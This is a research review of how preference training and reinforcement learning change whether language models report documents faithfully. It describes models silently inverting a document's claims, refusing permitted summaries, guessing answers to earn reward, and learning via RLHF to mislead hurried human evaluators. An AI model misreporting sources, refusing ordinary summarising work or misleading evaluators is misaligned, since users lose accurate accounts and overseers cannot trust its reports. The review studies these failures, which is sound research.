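An AI judge is a model that grades another model's answer against a reference answer. It should always follow the reference, even when the reference contradicts what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing the correct references with wrong ones. To grade correctly, a judge then had to accept an answer that matched the new reference and reject one that matched the old.

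GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers to a set of science questions correctly with the original references, but only 49.8%, about chance, with random replacements. The judge models mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. They were able to do the task, because their accuracy barely changed when the wrong reference agreed with what they had learned. Plausible replacements lowered accuracy less than random ones. The judges also followed the reference more often on facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge was presumably weaker.

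Changing the prompt helped only a little. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. Reasoning models lost much less. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version, and GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any test. Since step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o worse, the advantage of these models probably comes from their training as well as from the extra reasoning.

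*Task Matters* found the same bias in a check of 50 examples. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One question asked whether people can treat a toothache at home. The passage said they can and recommended motor oil, and the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o marked an answer that followed the passage as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The advice is dangerous, but the answer should have been graded against the passage.

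The researchers suspect that stronger models could make worse judges, and cite GPT-5.2's large drop when it was supposed to use its own knowledge. But GPT-5.2 followed the text too much in that test, which is the opposite of overruling a reference. Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 are more direct evidence, and they suggest that the problem is shrinking. The problem still matters for older studies of context reliance that used GPT-4o as the judge, because GPT-4o may have marked wrong some answers that correctly followed the text.

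## Does preference training change how faithfully models report a document?

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from several training stages to find out which stage makes models override a text. The largest change came with direct preference optimisation (DPO). After DPO, the models still summarised a document faithfully if its central claim matched what they had learned in training, but they misreported many more of the documents whose claims didn't match. Human raters did not choose the preferred answers in the training data for these checkpoints, so the results are only indirect evidence about human feedback.

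### Pairs of documents that differ in one claim

The team wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a template, about 264 words long on average, and differ only in the claim they present as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one pair, the confirming version concludes that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, and the opposing version concludes that they sleep best and most safely on their stomachs.

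The pairs fall into three groups:

- 386 safety pairs, about dangerous health advice, pseudoscience and social stereotypes
- 248 capability pairs, about plain facts and mathematics, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth
- 306 subjective pairs, about contested questions in politics, history and science, on which the team expected models to have no firm belief

Each of 22 checkpoints summarised every document in one sentence. An AI judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, then compared the summary with the document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. It counted as unfaithful if the model refused, weakened the claim (writing "claims" where the document has "confirmed"), called it false, added a correction, treated the document as satire or reported the opposite. The main measure is the gap between the two versions:

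$$\text{gap}=P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{confirming})-P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{opposing})$$

Every checkpoint had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The judge seems reliable enough for this purpose. It agreed with the majority of five human annotators about whether each of 100 summaries was faithful, though all 100 came from a single model.

### The gap at each stage

Two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, have public checkpoints saved after instruction tuning (SFT), after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The table gives their gaps in percentage points.

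| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Safety pairs: SFT → DPO | Capability pairs: SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 10.8 → 52.4 | 6.1 → 21.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 7.5 → 63.4 | 5.7 → 21.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 5.9 → 17.6 | 9.7 → 13.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 16.8 → 44.3 | 17.8 → 26.2 |

The gap in faithfulness between confirming and opposing documents at least doubled at the DPO stage in all four models, and RLVR removed little or none of it. Almost all the change came from the opposing documents. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu model summarised 97.1% of confirming documents faithfully before DPO and 96.7% after, but its rate on opposing documents fell from 92.9% to 65.5%.

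Safety pairs had the largest gaps after DPO, but the capability gap also grew in every model, so caution about harmful content can't fully explain the gaps. On the subjective pairs, the gap stayed within about 3 points of zero. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a document only when it has a confident belief. That may be right, but some of the "subjective" claims aren't very open to debate. One opposing document describes the Armenian genocide as a disputed claim that people exaggerate for political purposes, and the group average could hide a larger gap on documents like this.

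The table has no base models, so it can't show whether instruction tuning created the first few points of the gap. The team did include the base version of OLMo 3 7B in a second test, which didn't require it to write anything. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final model, sorted them into faithful and unfaithful, and had every checkpoint score them:

$$s_t(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log P_t(y\mid x)-\log P_t(y)\Big]$$

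Here $P_t$ is the probability that checkpoint $t$ gives to summary $y$, with or without the prompt $x$ that contains the document, and $|y|$ is the summary's length. The score is high if the document makes the summary much more probable. Every checkpoint scored the faithful summary higher in more than half of cases. On safety documents, this preference dropped sharply at the DPO stage and was weaker in the final model than in the base model. On the other two groups of documents, it was stronger in the final model than in the base model. For this model, post-training as a whole seems to have made faithful reporting less likely only on sensitive subjects.

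### Summaries that report the opposite

The most misleading failure is what Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, in which the summary states the opposite of the document's claim without indicating the change. One document concluded that nuclear radiation causes immediate death at any dose. The prompt told GPT-4o to report only what the document stated, but the model wrote that the study had refuted this claim. Unlike a refusal or a visible correction, such a summary gives readers no reason to check the source.

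In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model, silent inversion rose from 6.2% of opposing safety documents after SFT to 46.9% after DPO. Hedging also rose, from 2.3% to 4.9%, while faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, so most of the new inversions must have replaced faithful summaries. These results don't fit the paper's suggestion that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the override visible. The suggestion fits better when the models had to reason step by step before summarising. There, the 8-billion-parameter model's hedging on opposing documents fell from 26.0% to 11.2% at the DPO stage.

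The size of the rise depends heavily on the prompt. The 46.9% comes from runs with a one-line system prompt telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. These are the rates of silent inversion for the same model and the same safety documents under all four prompts:

| Prompt | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise, with system prompt | 6.2% | 46.9% |
| Summarise, no system prompt | 3.9% | 27.2% |
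| Reason first, with system prompt | 2.6% | 22.3% |
| Reason first, no system prompt | 4.7% | 1.8% |

In the last row, silent inversion became rarer after DPO, and the model's overall gap didn't grow (17.6 points before, 17.4 after). Because such small changes to the prompt can bring out or suppress the tendency, it looks much more like a default behaviour than a lost ability.

Other models responded differently. Without the system prompt, OLMo 3 32B silently inverted 6.7% of opposing safety documents before DPO and 17.6% after. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest overall gap, 32.3 points, but it refused to summarise 46.6% of these documents and silently inverted only 1.3%. Gemma 3 27B often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which keeps the summary faithful without endorsing the claim.

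### Other tasks and real documents

The team also gave the models the same documents with different instructions. They asked for a one-sentence answer about the study's conclusion, a choice of whether the document supports or contradicts a stated claim (or neither), or a copy of the conclusion in the document's own words. These are the gaps before and after DPO, all with the system prompt:

| Model | Summary | Summary after reasoning | Question | Support or contradict | Copy |
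|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 → 26.1 | 19.1 → 21.6 | 26.3 → 23.2 | 28.2 → 31.4 | 1.2 → 12.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 → 31.2 | 15.3 → 26.1 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.0 → 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 → 11.3 | 9.0 → 15.1 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 6.7 → 3.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 → 24.7 | 17.2 → 25.8 | 3.8 → 14.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

The gap grew in 17 of the 20 comparisons, so DPO affects more than plain summaries. But the size of the effect varies a lot by task. In the larger Tülu model, the gap grew sevenfold on plain summaries and less than threefold on every other task. On questions, the smaller Tülu model already had a gap of 26.3 points after SFT, and DPO lowered it slightly, so anyone who tested only with questions would have attributed the gap to instruction tuning.

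Models also misreport real documents, but less dramatically. Seven chat models summarised 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and 37–46% of their summaries were unfaithful by the judge's standard. Silent inversion almost disappeared, with 2 cases in 4,592 responses, and most of the unfaithful summaries weakened the claim instead. These rates probably overstate the problem, because it seems fair to write that a stranger on Reddit "claims" something. The posts also have no confirming versions, so the models might hedge just as often about accurate posts. The synthetic documents make false claims look as credible as possible, so their figures are not an estimate for everyday use.

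### Do the models still understand the documents?

All 22 checkpoints summarised between 94.5% and 99.3% of the confirming documents faithfully. A general loss of comprehension would have lowered these scores too, but they aren't conclusive on their own, because a model that recognises only that a document is about infant sleep could supply the right conclusion from parametric knowledge. The subjective documents provide better evidence because their conclusions are harder to guess. After DPO, the larger Tülu model still reported 94.1% of the opposing subjective documents faithfully. Its gap on the copying task was only 2.5 points, which shows that it could also copy out conclusions that it misreported in summaries.

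Instructions recover much of the lost faithfulness in some models. When the prompt asked for only what the document states, without added knowledge or judgement, GPT-4o's faithfulness rate on opposing documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%. The DPO-trained version of the larger Tülu model improved only from 65.5% to 77.2%. Four of the 15 models tested got worse, including Gemma 3 12B, which fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. It fell largely because the instruction also ruled out the disclaimers that had let it report a claim and openly disagree with it.

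Zahraei and colleagues also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on the two versions of each document and found that most of the difference lay along a single direction. Removing the activity along that direction raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28 out of 30. The team had picked those 30 documents by hand, so the result shows that the model can be made to report such claims, but not how often the method would work.

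These documents are easy to understand because they are short and each states its claim in three places. A model could pass all of these checks and still have become worse at combining two distant clauses of a contract.

### Who chose the preferred answers?

Tülu 3's developers collected four answers to each prompt from different models. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 271,000 such pairs.

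OLMo 3's training relied even less on judgement for about half of its preference pairs. In 125,000 of the pairs used for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the preferred answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with no rating at all (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered longer conversations. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the unrated pairs are useful because a consistent difference in quality between a strong and a weak model is enough to learn from.

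None of this is human feedback, because no person compared the answers, although people wrote many of the prompts and human ratings may have shaped GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Even the last stage of OLMo 3's training involves AI judgement, although it is called RLVR. For the chat model, about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts in that stage are general chat, and *Olmo 3* describes an AI judge that scores the answers to such prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained models on human ratings, but the study tests only finished versions of their models, so it can't show what those ratings changed.

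GPT-4o's rating scheme could widen the gap. A faithful summary of a false document repeats its false claims, so a rater asked to score truthfulness might mark it down. This would affect plain facts as well as sensitive subjects, which fits the results. But the study didn't check how GPT-4o rated such summaries, or how many pairs included any.

### What in the training data widens the gap?

Zahraei and colleagues suspected safety training in particular. They expected the preference data to contain pairs in which a faithful summary of a harmful claim is the rejected answer. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Tülu 3 data twice, once with everything and once without the examples in which the assistant refuses, warns or moralises. An AI classifier identified those examples, and the team repeated some of the remaining ones to keep the amount of data the same. These are the gaps after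 DPO:

| Training data | Safety pairs | Capability pairs | Subjective pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| Safety examples removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Safety training appears to play a smaller role in unfaithfulness on safety documents than the paper claims in calling it a primary driver. Removing the safety examples cut the models' average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, yet about four-fifths of the gap on safety documents remained, and the gap on capability documents grew. The classifier may have missed some safety examples, but something else in the data, or in DPO itself, probably accounts for most of the gap.

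The team next looked for a bias in the preferences themselves. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so they tested one that the Tülu 3 developers had released, which was trained on similar preferences. For each opposing document, they wrote a faithful and an unfaithful response in two formats, using fixed templates so that style wouldn't affect the scores. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of subjective pairs, 78.6% of safety pairs and 78.0% of capability pairs. The average margin was about four times as large on subjective documents as on safety documents, so the reward for faithfulness was weakest on the kind of document that the models reported least faithfully.

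The match is much weaker in the detailed results. For plain facts, the reward model preferred the unfaithful response 77% of the time. But for one set of documents about social stereotypes, it preferred the faithful response in 93.9% of pairs, even though this was among the subjects on which the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu model did worst. In a second test, which used actual model-written summaries, the reward model slightly preferred the unfaithful ones on safety documents, but the preference was not statistically significant. The researchers think it was responding to their fluency. Neither test shows that the preference data taught the models to override documents, though both suggest that it did little to discourage this.

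In the third experiment, the team reran DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu SFT model, using 1,119 new preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected answer was an unfaithful one. The resulting gap was 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points for the released DPO model under the same prompt.

That comparison makes the new pairs look more effective than they were. The model's gap was only 6.3 points under that prompt before any DPO, so the gap grew even when every pair rewarded faithfulness. On opposing documents, the faithful share was 88.4% before DPO, 86.7% with the new pairs and 74.1% in the released model. The new run also left out the roughly 271,000 ordinary pairs, and that alone might have avoided most of the damage. A fairer test would add the new pairs to the ordinary ones, or compare them with 1,119 ordinary pairs.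 The team didn't measure whether the retrained model was still as helpful or safe.

### Separating DPO from its data

Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the gap comes from DPO itself or from the preference pairs used for training. Blank and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that could separate these causes, in the same two training pipelines but for a different behaviour. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, all of which the models answered correctly, then had the user object and counted how often a model switched to a wrong answer.

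In OLMo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Training on only the Qwen pairs produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small Qwen model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The direction of the change therefore came from the data. They then trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of preferred and rejected models, and could predict much of the variation in the results from

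$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers give in to the user. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

Training the model to imitate only the preferred answers caused less than half of the increase, while six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers caused at least as large an increase as DPO. The model could hardly have learned the habit from direct examples, because only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the assistant wrongly giving in.

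If faithfulness to documents works the same way, preference pairs that contain no documents could still teach a model to override documents. That would explain why removing the safety examples helped so little. No one has tested this by swapping the models that write the answers and measuring the gap.

However, the two behaviours don't always rise together. At the DPO stage, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model became slightly less likely to give in to users, while its gap on documents grew by 20 points. The smaller OLMo model became much more likely to give in, but its gap grew by only 6 points. It's plausible that the same training would push the two behaviours in opposite directions, because giving in means accepting the prompt's content too readily, while misreporting a document means accepting it too little.

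### Which texts do models follow after each stage?

Post-training can also change which kinds of text a model uses. Wangsajaya and colleagues measured this in four Llama and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each question with a supplied text, they recorded whether the model gave the text's answer, along with features of the text such as its length, fluency and how many words it shares with the question. They then calculated how well each feature separated the texts the model followed from those it didn't. A score of 0.5 means the feature makes no difference. A score of 0.7 for length would mean that a randomly chosen followed text is longer than a randomly chosen ignored one 70% of the time.

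SFT made all four models more likely to follow short, fluent texts that repeated words from the question. (The results show a growing preference for shorter texts, although the paper's abstract mentions "high length".) This could matter in practice, since the relevant clause of a licence may be long, awkward and worded quite differently from the user's question. Accuracy didn't improve as these preferences grew, so the models seem to have learned a shortcut for deciding when to use a text.

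DPO affected the two models differently. In Llama-3.2-1B, it returned the preferences to roughly where they had been before SFT. In Llama-3.1-8B, it strengthened the preference for texts that share words with the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' different preference data. In the 8B model's data, the preferred answers shared more words with the question than the rejected ones did (an overlap of 0.192 compared with 0.161), while in the 1B model's data the two were nearly equal (0.158 and 0.150). The explanation is plausible but rests on two models that also differ in size. Also, the overlap is a property of the answers, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the pairs never directly compare one supplied text with another. RLVR mostly preserved DPO's effects.

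DPO on AI-labelled pairs doesn't always make a model override its documents. The 1-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on knowledge conflicts stayed at about 0.8–0.9 throughout SFT and DPO. Its accuracy at verifying real claims against evidence stayed at about 0.5, where guessing would give 0.33. The conflict tests used a prompt that introduced a reading comprehension question, which makes the user's wishes clearer than a bare request for a summary does. Size may matter too. In the summary tests, the finished Llama 3.1 model had a gap of 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model may have too little firmly learned knowledge to override a document.

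## What happens when the reward cannot check the source, and when it can?

DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. A source-blind reward gives an answer the same score whatever the document contains.

### How a source-blind reward changes the answers

As in the derivation of DPO, the best model under the RLHF objective is found by multiplying each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the divergence penalty.

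Take the licence that allows sublicensing without consent, with some invented numbers. Before RLHF, the model gives the faithful answer ("no consent needed") with probability 0.7 and the plausible wrong one ("consent needed") with probability 0.3. The reward model scores the wrong answer 0.2 higher, because it sounds like normal legal advice. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the probability of the wrong answer becomes

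$$\frac{0.3\,e^{0.2/0.1}}{0.7+0.3\,e^{0.2/0.1}}=\frac{2.217}{2.917}\approx 0.76$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.5 it would be only 0.39, and with 0.05 it would be 0.96.

A reward that cannot check the source weakens the model's use of it only when the unfaithful answer scores higher on something else the reward measures, such as fluency, confidence or agreement with common knowledge. If both answers earned the same reward, their probabilities would stay at 0.7 and 0.3.

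The same reward would help with an ordinary licence, where "consent needed" is the faithful answer. If that answer starts with a probability of 0.7, it rises to about 0.95. Because the reward cannot check the source, it multiplies the odds of "consent needed" by the same factor, $e^2$ or about 7.4, whichever licence is in the prompt. If nine licences in ten are ordinary, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 87%, while accuracy on the unusual ones falls from 70% to 24%. A developer who looked only at the average would think the model had become better at using the licence in the prompt.

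The formula describes a fully trained model that can adjust every answer separately. Real training usually stops earlier, and what a model learns from one prompt also changes its answers to others.

### Do reward models use the prompt?

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model on a dataset published by Anthropic of 161,000 human choices between assistant replies. They then deleted more and more of the conversation before each pair of replies, starting from the beginning. With the whole conversation, the reward model picked the reply people had preferred 72.0% of the time. This fell to 68.5% with 90% of the conversation deleted, and to 61.8% with 97% deleted. Guessing would give 50%, so even with 97% deleted, the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing.

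This overstates the neglect, because a user's latest request comes at the end of a conversation. Dou and colleagues found much of the information needed to judge a reply there, so the last tenth may have held most of what mattered. A stricter test is to change the relevant words and see whether the score changes accordingly. The researchers tried this by hand on a few chosen examples, editing the conversation so that a good reply no longer suited it. The reply still earned a fairly high score, but these examples can't show how common this is.

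To correct the problem, they had a language model mark the parts of each conversation that mattered for judging the reply, and added a term to the training loss that raised the reward model's attention to those parts. The reward model's average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose only from 58.8% to 60.7%. The effect on the language model trained with those rewards was larger, especially for summaries of Reddit posts, where a good judgement depends on the post. Its summaries won 62% of comparisons against those of a model trained with the standard reward, and lost 29%. In helpful dialogue, it won 38% and lost 22%. These comparisons judged whole answers, so they don't show how many unsupported claims the better reward removed.

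*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (2025) makes a similar diagnosis on the same Anthropic data, and warns that a model in training can exploit a reward model's misplaced attention. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) reports that preference models make only partial use of added context. But the context in that work is a criterion or a description of the user, not a source document.

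Judging answers is even harder when the document is long. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave four language models a document, a question and two answers, and asked which answer was better and why. When the text was under 1,000 tokens, most of them judged well, and the best was almost always right about questions on a single document. At 4,000 tokens, the accuracy of all four fell below 50%. A judge with 70 billion parameters did hardly better on long texts than one with 8 billion.

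Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens. Ignoring the document can't fully explain scores this low, because a judge could still get half the pairs right by guessing. Tang and colleagues found that judges often broke the required format on long inputs, or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. A developer who used such a judge as a reward would get mostly noise, whatever the reason for the errors.

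Further training helped with some tasks. The team first had a strong model judge the answers using only the crucial passages, then put the irrelevant text back to make long training examples with reliable labels. After training on these examples and a round of preference training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 45% to 68% on summaries, but only from 38% to 52% on questions about long documents, which is still close to chance.

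Some reward models are more sensitive to faithfulness. The Tülu 3 reward model, for instance, usually scored a faithful response to a short document above an unfaithful one.

### Why developers kept to short prompts

Many developers have avoided the problem by leaving long documents out of reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team used only short prompts at this stage, even for Qwen2.5-Turbo, a model built for very long inputs. The team explains in its technical report that reinforcement learning on long inputs takes a lot of computation and that few reward models score them suitably. It also reports that training on short prompts still brought the model's answers on long inputs closer to human preferences. "Short" is relative, since the team also uses the word for supervised examples of up to 32,768 tokens, which is long enough for many contracts.

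The results for long-document judges support the second reason. By 2026 some researchers were training on much longer inputs, but *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ramos, Alves and Martins, 2026) still describes such training as relatively unexplored for methods in which the model learns from its own answers.

When this stage uses only short prompts, neither the reward nor the divergence penalty applies to answers about long documents, so nothing in the stage directly protects the model's ability to read them. That ability does not necessarily weaken as a result.

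### The dispute over misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show how a poor reward can affect answers about a text. The researchers used QuALITY, a test with questions about long stories. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. During training, the reward rose but accuracy did not. The rate at which human evaluators with limited time accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1%. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

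Another research team later inspected the code and objected that the setup was unusual. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded, not on whether its answer was correct. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story. According to a check with GPT-4o, that was too little to settle the question in 86–88% of cases.

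The second team first reproduced the original training result, with rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. By the end, the model was choosing the same option, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. (Even the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning chose B in 88.5% of cases.) The team then made these changes:

- Both the reward model and the model in training received the whole story.
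- Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 7B, which can't take such long inputs.
- The model reasoned before it answered, and the reward model had a prompt that told it to weigh evidence from the story.

Accuracy now rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original. When the team kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain. Even without that access, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompts must have removed that pattern. The model's and the reward model's access to the story changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

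Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They meant the reward model without the passage to imitate real raters with little time, who can't check long articles either. They added that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short and that many companies can't afford reinforcement learning on long texts. They still considered the misleading behaviour unintended because they had not rewarded or demonstrated deception directly.

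The reply is partly convincing about the reward, since hurried raters surely do approve plausible answers they haven't checked. But a hurried rater can look something up, and in the earlier debate experiments that Wen and colleagues cite as a model, judges without the text at least had a tool that verified quotations. The defence of the shortened stories is weaker, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would be unlikely to remove the evidence from most of them.

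The second team reran only one version of the reading experiment, using a reward model trained on general human preferences. In this corrected run, reinforcement learning made the model considerably better at answering from a story. The original reading result is poor evidence that RLHF damages reading when both the model and the reward have access to the text. The general risk remains open, since the team didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models on the programming task, where the original paper had also found more misleading answers.

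### Rewarding the answer in the text

The opposite approach is to build a reward whose answer key changes with the document. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, took questions with Wikipedia passages and replaced the true answer in each passage with another name of the same type. A program then scored the model's response:

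- a reward if the response contained the new answer and not the original
- an equally large penalty if it contained the original
- a separate penalty if it contained neither

The program never reads the passage, but only a model that uses the passage can earn the reward reliably. The team trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, and kept the standard penalty for diverging from the original model. They tested it on questions it could answer correctly from memory, each with a passage altered to give a different answer. Llama-2-7b-chat gave the passage's answer 46.0% of the time before training and 94.9% after. Supervised training on the correct answers reached 92.4%.

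The reward could reinforce the right kind of answer only if the model sometimes produced it. The base version of Llama 2 started at 10.2% and made little progress until about 2,000 episodes into training, when its responses began to include answers from the passages. It finished at 82.9%. A much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached only 24.0%.

The training didn't always help on other material. On a set of multiple-choice questions with more coherent false evidence, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 77.1% for Vicuna-7B but fell from 73.5% to 64.9% for Llama-2-7b-chat, the model that had done best on the altered passages. Llama-2-7b-chat's score on school mathematics problems also fell, from 21.7% to 17.1%, though supervised training lowered it more, to 14.1%.

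### The same starting model, three kinds of training

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, had much less success with reinforcement learning. They trained one instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in nine ways and measured how much it relied on context for 1,089 facts it had already learned. Before this training, the model gave the supplied text's answer in 55.8% of the cases where it gave either that answer or the one it had learned.

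| Training | Change in context reliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary questions, four versions | +0.4 to +3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the text's contradicting answer | +0.8 |
| Supervised, no conflicts | +2.5 |
| Supervised, mostly conflicts | +6.2 |
| DPO, preferring the text's answer | +8.7 |

The highest reinforcement learning result came from a prompt that emphasised the evidence, not from a different reward, and it shrank to an average of +1.7 over four runs. Training with a reward for matching the reference answer did raise the model's F1 score on ordinary questions about supplied passages from 44.2 to 56.3, but the model didn't rely more on the text when it contradicted what the model remembered. Such contradictions are rare in ordinary questions, so the model can earn the same reward by answering from memory or from the text.

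That doesn't explain the second row, where the reward did favour the contradicting text. A likely reason lies in the algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to each prompt, here eight, and compares each reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0, $A_i$ is about 2.65 for the successful answer and about −0.38 for each of the others. If all eight earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for every answer, and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt. This happened on 61.3% of the training prompts. Gupta and Gupta then tried a short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, so that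 the model would give the text's answer more often. It did, but about 62% of prompts still had uniform rewards, and reinforcement learning added only 0.1 points.

PPO instead compares each reward with a second network's prediction, so it can still learn from a prompt on which every answer fails. This may be one reason the earlier team's reward worked so much better. But that team also used larger models and tested on the same kind of altered passage it used in training, while the GRPO result with the conflict reward comes from a single run of 200 steps. Gupta and Gupta limit their conclusion to their own recipes and cite two other studies in which reinforcement learning improved grounding when the reward directly scored the use of evidence.

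DPO did best by far on the type of conflict it had trained on. There, context reliance rose from 58.6% to 96.4%, and in four other models of up to 7 billion parameters it ended between 94% and 98%. But in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, DPO had made models misreport more of the documents that contradicted what they had learned. The algorithm was the same, so the preference pairs are the most likely cause of the difference, although the tasks also differed, with one-sentence summaries in one case and short answers in the other.

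Context reliance can evidently rise while performance on a comprehension test falls. On ordinary questions with passages, F1 fell by 3 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 9.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, but didn't change in the smallest model. F1 also falls when correct answers are worded differently from the reference, so these drops don't necessarily mean that more answers were wrong.

The gains seem to draw on an ability the model already had. In the smallest model, seven of the eight attention heads that mattered most for following the text were the same before and after DPO. The researchers also found the direction in the starting model's internal activity that separated text-following from memory-following answers. Pushing the starting model along this direction recovered 35% of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects. The starting model had already been through instruction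 tuning.

### Teaching a model when to answer

A model that has learned only to repeat the text's answer hasn't learned what to do when the text has none. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested this with a pair of documents for each question. One document contains the answer, and the other is nearly identical but lacks the key information, like the licence with its sublicensing clause deleted. The prompt told the model to use only the document and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient.

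Of 39 models, 35 answered when they lacked enough evidence more often than they abstained when they had it. The count includes some models twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48.7% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on 8.7% of the answerable ones. Reasoning raised the share of unanswerable questions answered in 10 of the 12 Qwen models tested both ways. In Qwen3.6-27B, that share rose from 27.9% to 56.6%.

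The team suspects that models learn to guess during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". This explanation is plausible, but the team tested finished models, so the results can't show at which stage of training the habit arose.

For their own training, the researchers used GRPO with a reward that depends on which document the model received:

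| Document | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks the answer | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If each question appears once with each document, a model that ignores the document can't average above zero. Always abstaining earns −1 and +1, and always answering earns at most +1 and −1. A model that checks the document can earn +1 every time.

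After this training, Llama-3.1-8B both answered correctly and abstained when it should in 61.0% of pairs for questions that combine several facts, up from 30.0%. For single-fact questions, the share rose from 39.5% to 75.3%. The model also got better at using documents that contradict real-world facts, though it still answered only 47.0% of those questions correctly, up from 29.6%. The test documents were built the same way as the training documents, which probably helped. The model's scores on general knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed.

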